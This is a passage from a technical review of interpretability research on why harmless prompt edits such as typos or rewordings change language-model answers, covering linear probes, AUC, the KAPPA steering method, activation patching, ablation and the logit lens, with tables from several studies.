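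When the label has two values, such as true and false, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. If a typo halved every score, a program with a cutoff of 0.5 would call all six statements false. The AUC would still be 0.78, because the order of the scores would not change.

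A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the hidden state, but not that the model uses that information. For example, a state might contain two numbers, where later layers use the first to choose a planet and ignore the second. If the second tracks the right answer better, a probe will learn to read it and will be more accurate than the model. Changing that number would alter the probe's reading but not the model's answer. The classifier that Sclar and colleagues trained to recognise prompt layouts has the same limit, because its success doesn't show that the layout influenced any particular answer.

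A failed probe is hard to interpret too. The information may be at another layer, or in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, or the probe may have had too few examples to learn from.

### Correct answers that the model does not give

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose an option. Each prompt ended with an unfinished line such as "The correct answer is (". The *knowledge probe* learned to predict the correct option, and the *prediction probe* the option the model would choose. The table shows how much more accurate the knowledge probe was than the model.

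| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Probe's advantage | Llama-3.1-8B | Probe's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | +21.3 points | 56.7% | +19.6 points |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| GSM8K with answer options | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8% | +0.2 | 74.0% | −0.6 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
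| ARC-Challenge | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

The prediction probes often identified the option the model was about to choose with more than 90% accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the hidden state therefore contained both that option and signs of a better one. Park and colleagues conclude that many errors occur because the model fails to use knowledge it has, which fits the output-mapping account. On most of the knowledge benchmarks, however, there was almost no gap between the model's answers and the knowledge probe's. On ARC-Challenge, for example, Qwen and its knowledge probe chose the same option 98.5% of the time.

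None of these results involves a prompt edit. The researchers compared 32 prompt formats for each benchmark and used only the one under which the model spread its choices most evenly over the options, so the gap on TruthfulQA exists within a single format. The gap shows that a probe can find signs of the right answer in a model's hidden states even when the model chooses a wrong one, but these results don't establish whether this happens when a typo changes an answer.

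Park and colleagues also measure the gap as the share of questions on which the probe and the model disagree. On GSM8K, Qwen and its probe disagreed on almost 40% of questions, but their accuracy differed by only 2.5 points. When they disagreed, the probe was right only slightly more often than the model, so most of the disagreement can't come from knowledge that the model failed to use.

The same benchmark shows the limits of probing a hidden state before the model starts to write. Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.6% accuracy on GSM8K when it wrote out its own answers without seeing options, but neither its direct choice among options nor the probe got much above 50%. The model apparently worked out most of the answers while writing, so a probe at the end of the prompt could detect little. On Qwen3-14B, the knowledge probe scored 56.6% against the model's 63.5%, so it missed information that the model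 used.

### Making the answer follow the probe

Park and colleagues then tried to close the gap by changing the hidden state as the model ran. Their method, KAPPA, moves the state until the prediction probe gives the same scores as the knowledge probe. Among all the movements that would achieve this, it picks the smallest:

*h*′ = *h* + *W*(*W*ᵀ*W*)⁻¹(*k* − *p*)

Here *W* holds the prediction probe's weights, and *k* and *p* are the lists of scores from the knowledge and prediction probes. The difference *k* − *p* is the change required in each prediction score, and the terms in front of it convert that change into a shift of the hidden state. The prediction probe's scores for the new state are then *p* + (*k* − *p*) = *k*.

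In a simplified case, the hidden state is (1, −2, 0.7). The prediction probe uses only the first number and the knowledge probe only the second. For both, a positive number means Saturn and a negative one means Jupiter. The model is about to answer Saturn, although the knowledge probe indicates Jupiter. KAPPA changes only the first number, making the state (−2, −2, 0.7), so both probes now indicate Jupiter.

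In their experiments, Park and colleagues used a much stronger push, multiplying the knowledge scores by 30 when they adjusted one layer and by 10 when they adjusted several. With a factor of 30, the first number in the example would become −60.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before | With KAPPA on six layers | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
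| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 56.5% | 61.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, TruthfulQA | 71.6% | 77.7% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 63.5% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

In every row, accuracy moved towards that of the knowledge probe, even in the last row, where the probe was less accurate than the model. Adjusting a single layer in that case lowered accuracy further, to 53.0%.

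KAPPA shows that later layers respond to the directions the prediction probe found, which a probe alone can't show. But its accuracy gains are weak evidence about what the model knows. If the method makes a model's answers follow a classifier, it will raise accuracy whenever the classifier is more accurate than the model, however the classifier reaches its decisions.

### Knowledge or the benchmark's regularities

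The knowledge probe also had an advantage over the model because it was trained on questions labelled with their correct answers. Labels can help even without a probe. Adding one fixed vector, built from correct and incorrect answers to training questions, raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 62.3%.

This advantage is especially hard to interpret on *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans), because the correct answers to its 817 questions have a recognisable style. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of such cues, found that correct answers tend to be longer and more hedged, and that 25% of them open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of false answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions.

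The knowledge probes scored 76.3% on Llama and 80.1% on Qwen2.5, close to the decision tree's score. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Park and colleagues cut each question to four options. But a hidden state also encodes the wording of the options, so a probe could learn to score options that start with "No" higher without detecting anything the model represents as true.

The benchmark's developers respond to the criticism in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*. Their evaluations in 2021 and 2022 suggested that models weren't exploiting such stylistic cues significantly, though newer models might. This offers some reassurance about models that have never trained on the benchmark, but a probe trains on it directly and could learn the cues. The developers also released a version with two options per question, in which the wrong answer resembles the right one in form and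 length where possible. Training the knowledge probe on that version would be a good test of whether it needs the cues.

About half of the questions in BBQ give too little information to answer, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the knowledge probes chose it in 38% to 51%. Park and colleagues suggest that the model overrides what it has encoded because it is biased toward definite answers. However, a probe would learn to choose "undetermined" about half the time from the labels alone.

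Transfer between benchmarks is the best evidence that the probes learned something more general. Probes trained on TruthfulQA also worked to some extent on BBQ-Age, where they raised the agreement between the model's answers and the knowledge probe by 5.7 points. The two benchmarks use different option labels and different numbers of options, so the probes can't have learned only to favour a symbol. But a cautious answer is often correct on both benchmarks, and a general preference for caution would also transfer. Many other transfers had little effect. When Qwen2.5-7B answered TruthfulQA in its own words, KAPPA raised its accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%, or at most about 20 of the 817 questions.

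Style explains the probe results less fully for larger models. Qwen3-32B scored 79.5% on TruthfulQA by itself, and its knowledge probe scored about 89%, well above the decision tree. Some of the gap between the model and its probe may therefore reflect unused knowledge, but the 20-point gap for the smaller models probably overstates how much knowledge they fail to use.

### True and false statements in unfamiliar wording

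In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether superficial edits weaken the information itself. They gave ten open models true and false statements. Some were simple sentences, and others joined a benchmark question to a right or wrong answer. They then edited the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, rearranging the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, translating them into French or Spanish, or negating them.

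To measure how unfamiliar each version was, they used perplexity, which rises as a model finds a text harder to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

If a model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. For a model with public training data, prompt versions with higher perplexity shared fewer word sequences with that data.

Haller and colleagues measured separation with a linear probe, a small neural network, and P(True), which shows the model six examples and then asks whether a statement is correct. On the unedited simple sentences, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, and the same happened on three other datasets and in most of the models.

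A probe trained on clean text might fail on misspelt text because the typos move true and false statements to another region of the hidden-state space, while leaving them just as far apart. Haller and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on each version of the text and tested it on other statements with the same edit. If this probe also does poorly, the separation between true and false statements has probably weakened.

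Retraining the probe makes this a lenient test, because the rest of the model isn't retrained. If typos shift the information to a new direction, a new probe can find it there, but the later layers may still read from the old direction. A decline in the retrained probe's performance is therefore more worrying than the failure of a probe that wasn't retrained. Success after retraining would still not show that the model can use the information.

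Negation reverses the truth of a statement, so it has to be treated separately from harmless edits. The retrained neural network probe separated true from false negated statements as well as it did the originals, but it could have done so while ignoring the word "not". "Paris is not in France" still pairs two places that belong together, and "Paris is not in Spain" still pairs two that don't, so the probe only has to learn that the familiar pairing is now the false one. P(True), which involves no retraining, did noticeably worse on negated statements.

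Some of the other edits may have removed information that any reader would need to judge the statements. The typos changed between one and five characters at random positions, and one changed digit can turn a true date into a false one. If typos made a tenth of the true statements false, even a perfect judge of truth would have an AUC of about 0.95. The heaviest punctuation noise put a symbol after every five characters. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that such text is unlikely in normal use and say they wanted to make the statements unfamiliar rather than realistic.

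The differences between models are also uncertain. The decline was steepest in Llama-3.1-70B and almost absent in Gemma-3-4B. But the probes covered only six layers, and the choice among them depended on the unedited text. In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, four of the six were in the first 28 and the other two were among the last eight, so the probes missed a large part of the network where the separation may have survived.

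A flat AUC doesn't always indicate robustness, because an AUC that starts near chance has little room to fall. Haller and colleagues therefore left a 1B Llama model, which started at 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes. Gemma-3-4B may have a similar problem. Its linear probe had a slope of 0.00 on all four datasets, with a standard error of 0.00, but a probe that never learned to separate the statements would give the same result. Virology appeared to be one of the most robust MMLU topics in Llama-3.1-8B, but its AUC also started at 0.59.

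Unfamiliar wording does not fully explain the weaker separation. Translation weakened it sharply without raising perplexity, and the MMLU topics with the lowest perplexity were not the most robust. The history topics declined steeply, perhaps because their questions include passages of more than 200 words, which leave more room for the punctuation noise.

The result most relevant to the dispute about prompt edits comes from MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly in their ordinary wording. The probes separated true from false answers better on these questions than on the full set, but the separation weakened at about the same rate on both as the wording grew less familiar.

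Haller and colleagues judged correctness only on the unedited questions, though, so they can't say whether the model's answers flipped when the separation weakened. The two need not go together. AUC compares statements from different questions, while a multiple-choice answer depends only on the options to one question. Suppose the six scores in the earlier example came from three questions:

| | Score for the true answer | Score for the false answer |
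|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Question 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Question 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The true answer has the highest score on every question, so a model that chose by these scores would make no mistakes, even though the AUC is only 0.78. An edit could therefore lower the AUC from 1 to 0.78 without changing any answer.

This is still more direct evidence for the representation-shift account than the distances Liu and Chu measured, because it tracks a particular kind of information rather than any change in the hidden states. It doesn't conflict with the knowledge-probe results, which come from fixed wording. A model could fail to use what it encodes about a clean question and also encode less when the question is misspelt.

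### Changes behind the same answer

If harmless edits disturb a model internally, some of the disturbance may not reach the recorded answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for this kind of change in 50 open models. An *interaction* is the effect that a group of words has together, beyond the effects of its parts. They found it by masking words in the question and options, in every combination, and recording the log odds of the correct answer each time. For two words, such as the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner:

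interaction = *v*(both words) − *v*("green" only) − *v*("hand" only) + *v*(neither)

If the four log odds were 1.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0, the interaction would be 1.2. Interactions for larger groups use the same alternating signs, and all the interactions add up to the score for the full prompt.

Qin and colleagues compared interactions under templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" turned a correct answer about which animal does not lay eggs into a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even in examples where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

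The parts of a sum can change while the total stays about the same, just as individual answers can flip without changing total accuracy. The method works from output scores on prompts with missing words, so it doesn't observe hidden states directly and can't locate a change within the network.

The method may also magnify small differences. An interaction among ten words combines 2¹⁰, or 1,024, output scores. If a new template changed each score by a small independent amount, the interaction would typically change by √1,024, or 32, times as much as any one score. Interactions among many words would then look the least stable even if the model handled large and small groups equally well. Qin and colleagues did find that these interactions were the least stable. Their version of the method favours a few large interactions, which should reduce the problem, but how much of it remains is unclear.

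The study's sensitivity score divides the difference between two interactions by their average size, so it runs from 0 for no change to 2 for a reversed sign. The 50 models averaged between 1.27 and 1.75. Unrelated interactions with random signs and sizes spread evenly from 0 to 1 would average about 1.39. Keeping only interactions that are large under at least one template, as the study does, would not change that figure. Even the steadiest model is closer to unrelated interactions than to unchanged ones. Either changing capital letters thoroughly reorganises how models combine words, or much of the score is noise. The ranking of models probably still has some meaning, because those with lower scores also gave more consistent answers. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions tended to score lower, and solved examples in the prompt lowered the scores further.

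*How Language Models Compress and Compare* examines hidden states by building a token covariance map at each layer. The map records how similarly each pair of tokens departs from the prompt's average hidden state. The paper then calculates the map's effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns it contains. A map with four equally strong patterns has an effective rank of 4, but if one of the four accounts for 97% of the variation and the others for 1% each, the rank is about 1.2.

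In 14 models, the effective rank of the hidden states fell in the early or middle layers and rose again later. Shortening the instructions, lengthening them or reordering the options barely changed this pattern. The rank was lowest at the same layer before and after each edit, and the two curves had a correlation above 0.998. A prompt edit can therefore leave some aspects of a model's processing largely unchanged.

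The later layers were more sensitive, and harmless rewrites sometimes had a larger effect there than changes of meaning. A tighter comparison used sentences with the same number of tokens. It either reversed the relation, changing "Alice is left of Bob" to "Alice is right of Bob", or kept the relation and renamed the people Clara and David. Reversing the relation had the larger effect in both models, but the test covered only 50 pairs and its measure favours that result. The measure compares how strongly the context is linked to the correct option and to the wrong one. Reversing the relation swaps which option is correct, so the measure would have changed even if the map had stayed the same.

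Behaviour can also change when the map barely does. Accuracy could fall markedly when the prompt contained a second copy of a wrong option, even though the summary of the late layers hardly changed.

Models that read images provide clearer evidence that hidden states can distinguish meaning from wording. In *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026) asked five open models which of two captions fitted a picture, and kept only the cases in which a model chose correctly whichever order the captions came in. They measured how far the hidden state just before the answer was from a reference state for the same picture and a correct caption. In all five models, captions that contradicted the picture moved the state further from the reference than harmless rewordings did. The table shows the results for the three sizes of Qwen3VL.

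| Model | Distance, harmless rewording | Distance, contradictory caption | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 0.065 | 0.133 | 0.068 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 0.136 | 0.266 | 0.129 | 1.9 |

A model that recognises a wrong caption ought to represent it differently from a right one. Zhao and colleagues accept that the movement in hidden states may reflect this difference instead of fragility, although their paper's title suggests hidden strain. They also read the states at the layer where the response to contradictory captions was strongest, so the contrast may be smaller at other layers.

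The trend with model size depends on the measure, because the difference between the two distances grows in larger models while their ratio shrinks. A harmless rewording also moved the 8B model's hidden states slightly further than a contradiction moved the 4B model's, so raw distances can't show which model is more stable.

### From distance to meaning

If an edit left every hidden state at some layer unchanged, the remaining layers would compute the same output. A flip that starts inside the model therefore requires a change in the hidden states, but a change alone is not enough. It must also be in a direction that later layers use, and large enough to overcome the margin between the two answers.

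A more informative experiment would train a knowledge probe on several wordings and then apply it, without retraining, to new questions whose answers flip after a harmless edit. If the probe still predicts Jupiter when the model answers Saturn, the result supports the output-mapping account. If the probe also predicts Saturn, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have processed the question incorrectly or the probe may be detecting the answer the model is about to give. The second possibility is serious on benchmarks like ARC-Challenge, where the probe and the model almost always agree.

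Probing for what the question asks, instead of for its answer, would help. In the planet example, the probe would detect whether the question is about mass or moons. If the model had understood the question and only chosen badly, the probe would still detect mass. The probes of urgency in medical cases, described in a later section, work this way. Even then, the probe could be detecting information that the model doesn't use. To find out, researchers have to change the hidden states, for instance by copying them from one run into another, and see whether the answer changes.

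## Interventions on hidden states

An intervention changes a hidden state while the model runs, whereas a probe only reads it. If everything else stays the same, any difference in the answer must come from that change. KAPPA, the method that pushed a model's answers towards a probe's, was an intervention. Researchers who study prompt edits more often use *activation patching*, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another run.

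### Patching a clean run into an edited one

Take the planet question again, with Saturn as option A, Jupiter as option B and the typo "mas". A researcher can patch the clean run into the edited one in four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its hidden states. It answers B, whose logit is 3.0 above A's.
2. Run the model on the misspelt prompt. It answers A, and B's logit is now 1.0 below A's.
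3. Run the misspelt prompt again, but at one layer overwrite the final token's hidden state with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Record the new gap between the two logits, and repeat for other layers.

*Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow if-then rules, expresses the effect of a patch as a fraction:

recovery = (patched gap − edited gap) / (clean gap − edited gap)

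The results for an imaginary model with 32 layers might look like this:

| Layer patched | B's logit minus A's | Recovery | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0% | A |
| 8 | −1.0 | 0% | A |
| 16 | −0.2 | 20% | A |
| 20 | 1.8 | 70% | B |
| 32 | 3.0 | 100% | B |

Patching layer 8 does nothing because the final token's state does not yet contain the relevant information from the question. Patching layer 32 always works because the model computes its logits from that state alone. Copying every token's state at a single layer would also always work, provided the two prompts have the same number of tokens, because the later layers would receive nothing from the misspelt prompt. A repair is therefore informative only if it restores part of the run and could have failed.

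The effect of copying hidden states can depend heavily on which tokens' states are copied. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), learned vectors placed in front of a logic problem made a Qwen3.6 model change its answer. At layer 35 of 40, copying clean states for all the prompt's tokens undid 80% of the change in the answer's score, while copying only the state at the answer position undid 5%.

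A patch can also damage the output so badly that the model no longer favours any answer letter. To exclude these cases, *Test, then Route* records a flip only if A and B together keep at least 30% of the probability. Guo and colleagues proposed a similar check for first-token scores.

### Necessary parts, sufficient parts and the logit lens

Copying clean states into an edited run tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore the original answer. Copying edited states into a clean run tests whether the clean states were *necessary* for that answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows with an invented example that the two tests can disagree. In the example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words.

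If random words replace both "Nobel" and "Peace", restoring the head's output doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output does, because the neuron had already combined both words in the clean run. Yet corrupting either the head or the neuron in a clean run breaks the completion. Restoring outputs can therefore identify the last link in a chain but miss the earlier ones.

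Necessity tests have the opposite weakness, because damaging one component has little effect if another can do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of what a disabled one had contributed.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution instead of copying in another. The researcher replaces the component's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and looks at what changes. This removes everything the component was doing, including effects unrelated to the prompt edit. It can also push the model into states it would never reach in normal use. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that even patching experiments can lead to different conclusions depending on the metric and how the prompt is corrupted.

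The *logit lens* takes a hidden state from an earlier layer and applies the step that normally turns the final hidden state into logits, skipping the layers in between. It does not change the run. In the planet example, it might show no preference among the letters at layer 16 and a clear lead for B at layer 26. It can miss information that later layers have yet to convert into a preference for particular tokens.

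### How a model settles on a letter

Knowing how a model normally chooses an answer letter helps us study how a prompt edit disturbs that choice. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied the normal process in three small open models in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. In one of their tasks, the prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. The task needs almost no knowledge, since the model only has to find the letter beside "yellow".

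In one experiment, researchers ran each question twice with the correct option in different places, then patched the final token's hidden state from one run into the other. In Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, patches before layer 24 left the predicted letter unchanged, while a patch at layer 24 switched it to the other run's letter. By patching smaller components, they traced this effect to a single attention head. These results are causal evidence that the head affects the predicted letter, which Rosenthal and colleagues' correlation between attention and accuracy could not provide.

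Under the logit lens, the letter's score rose only afterwards, with the largest increases at layers 26 and 29. The model therefore selected an answer in one layer and raised its score over the next few. The same layers mattered on HellaSwag and MMLU, even though the model was much less accurate on those benchmarks.

Olmo settled on unusual labels at a later layer. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, it first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the correct letters only at layer 29. Layer 29 was also decisive when Wiegreffe and colleagues patched hidden states between lettered and numbered versions of a question that had the correct option in the same position. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the chosen option and layer 29 the symbol at that position.

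If so, decision and expression are partly separate in this model, and new labels could disrupt how it expresses an answer without changing its decision. Training records also suggest that matching options to letters is a separate skill. Olmo's accuracy on the colour task rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while it still did poorly on harder benchmarks. But the patching experiments used only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions, so they don't show what happens when a prompt edit changes the answer.

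### Three models and 677 arithmetic problems

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, applied these methods to flips. They edited 677 GSM8K problems in ways that should not matter, changing the characters' names in 341 and the format of numbers in 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". For each of three models, they then took the first 60 flips and patched clean hidden states into the edited run, one layer at a time.

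They also tried ablation. Besides attention, each layer of these models has a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. The last column shows how many failures disappeared when they set this part to zero in some single layer.

| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | Flips overall | Repaired by patching | Repaired by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
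| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

Han and colleagues conclude that failures are localised in Llama, where intervening on one layer can repair them, but are spread across the network in the other two models.

The paper counts a flip only when the model answers the original prompt correctly and the edited version incorrectly. Because the flip rates leave out changes from wrong to right, they may overstate the drop in accuracy. The paper doesn't report accuracy for either version, so readers can't check the net change.

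The rates are shares of all pairs, including those where the model got the original wrong, so Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the original number problems. If it solved 75%, writing "5 dollars" for "$5" made 84% of its correct answers wrong. A harmless change of format should not do as much damage as Zhu and colleagues' letter swaps did when they scrambled digits.

Scoring could explain some of these flips. The prompt asked for the answer after a row of hash signs, and any output that differed from the correct answer counted as a flip. A correct solution without the hash signs could therefore count as a flip, and so could "18 dollars" if the program compared it with "18". The paper does not explain how the program scored either case. Answers like "18 dollars" might be more common when the prompt spells out "dollars", which would help explain why number edits caused more flips than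 new names.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that failures of this kind were common on open-ended mathematics, but they were rare in Verma's test of hash signs on GSM8K. Rescoring the saved replies by their last number would show how much of the 28.8% to 45.1% is real.

The lack of a random control is a more serious problem for the patching results. Ablation puts no information from the clean prompt into the edited run, yet it repaired 46 of Llama's failures, slightly more than patching did. It also repaired almost half of Qwen's failures, while patching repaired none. Many of these wrong answers seem to have been easy to change, so a successful repair is weak evidence of where the error arose.

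Trying every layer also makes it more likely that one of the ablations will restore the right answer by chance. If a random disturbance had a 5% chance of restoring it at each layer, independently of the other layers, trying 32 layers would repair about 81% of failures at least once. In Llama, the ablation worked on average at about five of the 32 layers.

Qwen's zero is also odd because replacing the states of all the changed tokens after the first layer should turn the edited prompt almost back into the original, and so repair most failures. But "$5" and "5 dollars" may have different numbers of tokens. If the positions did not line up, the patch would have put clean states in the wrong places, and the zero might reflect that misalignment rather than failures spread across the network.

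To support their classification, Han and colleagues attempted lasting repairs. They used a form of *steering*, adding the average difference between original and edited prompts to the hidden states. This repaired 12.2% of Llama's failures, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. The order fits their prediction, but the gap between Llama and Qwen is small enough to be due to chance, and they do not report how many correct answers the steering broke.

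### Predicting which rewrites fail

Hu and colleagues worked with larger models and used random controls. They began by asking which rewrites make a model fail. Their main data came from 500 MMLU questions, each with six published kinds of rewrite, such as added irrelevant information or a sentence recast as "It is ... that". They kept the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original wording and recorded three numbers for each rewrite:

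- the clean margin, which is the correct letter's margin on the original question;
- the size of the internal change, which is the distance between the final token's hidden states in the two versions at a chosen layer;
- the growth of that change, which is the distance at a slightly later layer divided by the first distance.

If the distance is 60 at the first layer and 96 at the second, the growth is 1.6. A logistic regression then combined the three numbers into an estimated risk of failure. Hu and colleagues tested the regression on questions and kinds of rewrite that were not in its training data. AUROC is another name for the AUC in the previous section.

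| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites tested | 2,394 | 2,568 |
| Correct answers that became wrong | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| AUROC, clean margin alone | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| AUROC, all three numbers | 0.953 | 0.910 |

The margin alone predicts failures well, as the half-margin argument would suggest, but the internal change improves the prediction even among rewrites of the same question. For 92 questions, Qwen failed on some rewrites and succeeded on others. When Hu and colleagues paired a failed rewrite with a successful one of the same question, a combination of the size and growth of the internal change ranked the failed one as riskier 81% of the time.

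However, "predict" may be too strong a word. For Qwen, the size and growth come from layers 52 and 54 of 64. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that Olmo had selected its letter three quarters of the way through the network, which would be layer 48 in Qwen. If Qwen works similarly, the score partly detects a flip that has already happened. Measurements up to layer 48 raised the AUROC to 0.877, barely above that of the margin alone.

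The result also did not fully transfer to ReClor, a set of reading questions that require logical reasoning. For Qwen, the margin alone reached 0.956 and the three-number score 0.926, though this comparison rests on only 15 failed rewrites. The three-number score also put the average risk at 10%, four times the real rate.

Some of the MMLU rewrites were not harmless. A strict AI screen later rejected more than half of a sample of 504, including all those that recast a sentence as "It is ... that". But failures were about as common among accepted rewrites (8.6%) as among rejected ones (7.4%), and the AUROC barely changed.

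Hu and colleagues also used the score to search for risky new rewrites without looking at the model's answers. Qwen failed on 20.0% of the rewrites the search finally selected, compared with 2.5% of a low-risk group. The search found no new type of wording behind the failures.

### Same size, different direction

Liu and Chu's bound on changes in log probability left out the direction of the movement in hidden states. Hu and colleagues measured how much that direction matters. They split the change at the later layer into a part along the original difference and a part at right angles to it. If the layers stretch the original difference by a factor 1 + *q* and add a sideways part ρ times as long as that difference, Pythagoras' theorem gives

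growth² = (1 + *q*)² + ρ²

Suppose the difference has a length of 10, and the layers preserve it but add a perpendicular part of length 7.5. The new length is √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5, which is 1.25 times the original. Reversing the added part gives the same growth. But if one direction raises Saturn's score and the opposite direction raises the score of Jupiter, the correct answer, only the first can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

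A test of this in Qwen used 44 questions, each with one failed and one successful rewrite. Replacing the failed run's sideways direction with the successful run's, while keeping all the lengths the same, repaired 33 of the 44 failures (75%). Random sideways directions repaired about 39%, presumably because removing the harmful direction already helps. In the reverse test, the failed run's direction made 34% of the successful rewrites fail, compared with about 1% for random directions.

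Because the lengths stayed fixed, this is good evidence that direction matters by itself. Han and colleagues needed a random control because even random directions repaired more than a third of failures.

A simpler test moved the final token's state at layer 54 towards its value in the clean run. Moving it halfway repaired 51% of 187 failures, and replacing it completely repaired 81%. On a subset of 72 failures, random movements of the same length as the halfway one repaired under 3%. Complete replacement did not repair every failure because the other tokens' states still came from the rewritten prompt, and the layers after 54 could draw on them.

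### Repairs and option order

Hu and colleagues then tried to repair failures by patching one component, layer 54's attention output at the final token. Their first test, on ReClor, found no clear average benefit, and only three of its 244 rewrites had failed. An exploratory analysis suggested that patching might not help on average because some rewrites make the correct answer more likely, and restoring the clean state undoes that gain.

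They therefore decided to judge the repair only on failures and tested it on 250 new questions. It fixed 13 of 27 failures, while 108 random changes of the same size fixed none.

Next they presented the questions in four option orders, so that each option appeared once under each letter. They kept only the questions that Qwen answered correctly in all four orders in the original wording. This excluded 12 of the 27 earlier failures, so many of those had come from questions on which reordering the options was enough to disturb the answer. The remaining rewrites produced 37 failures across the four orders:

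| Change to the attention output | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Towards the same question's clean run | 16 of 37 |
| Random direction, same size | 0 of 148 |
| Direction from another question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 |
| Direction from another question with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 |

The 37 failures came from 32 rewrites. Of these, 28 failed in only one option order and none failed in all four.

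This matters for the dispute over what a flip means. Language models read from left to right, so in a prompt that puts the question before its options, the hidden states of the question's tokens are the same in every order. If the rewrite had made the model misread the question completely, it should usually have failed in all four. The rewrite and the order must have worked together, as in this invented example:

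| Margin of the correct answer | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the order | −0.8 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Original question (2.0 before the order's effect) | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Rewritten question (0.5 before the order's effect) | −0.3, wrong | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Here the rewrite weakens the model's preference for the correct answer in every order, but the model answers incorrectly only when the order also weakens that preference. This pattern is evidence against a complete misreading, but it doesn't rule out every version of the representation-shift account, because the weakening could still begin with a small shift in how the model represents the question.

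The comparison with other questions was meant to test whether the repair merely supplies the correct letter, but it is a weaker test than it appears. Each borrowed direction is the difference between the clean and rewritten runs of another question, and only 11 of those 357 rewrites had failed. In the rest, the model chose the correct letter in both runs, so subtracting one from the other would remove most of the information about the letter. A failed rewrite would leave more of it, because one run leads to the correct letter and the other to a wrong one.

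Another result suggests that the component does carry the answer letter. When Hu and colleagues inserted its clean output from a different option order, Qwen chose the letter that had been correct in that order in 24.8% of cases, compared with 0.5% without the replacement. This replacement was typically about five times as large as the ordinary repair, so the two are not directly comparable. They accept that their controls do not rule out every explanation based on the answer letter.

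### Swapping "correct" and "incorrect" prompts

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *StateSwap*, patched hidden states between two prompts, one telling the model to pick out the correct options and the other to pick out the wrong ones. Both prompts lead to the same answer key but call for opposite replies, so this is a larger change than a typo or a paraphrase.

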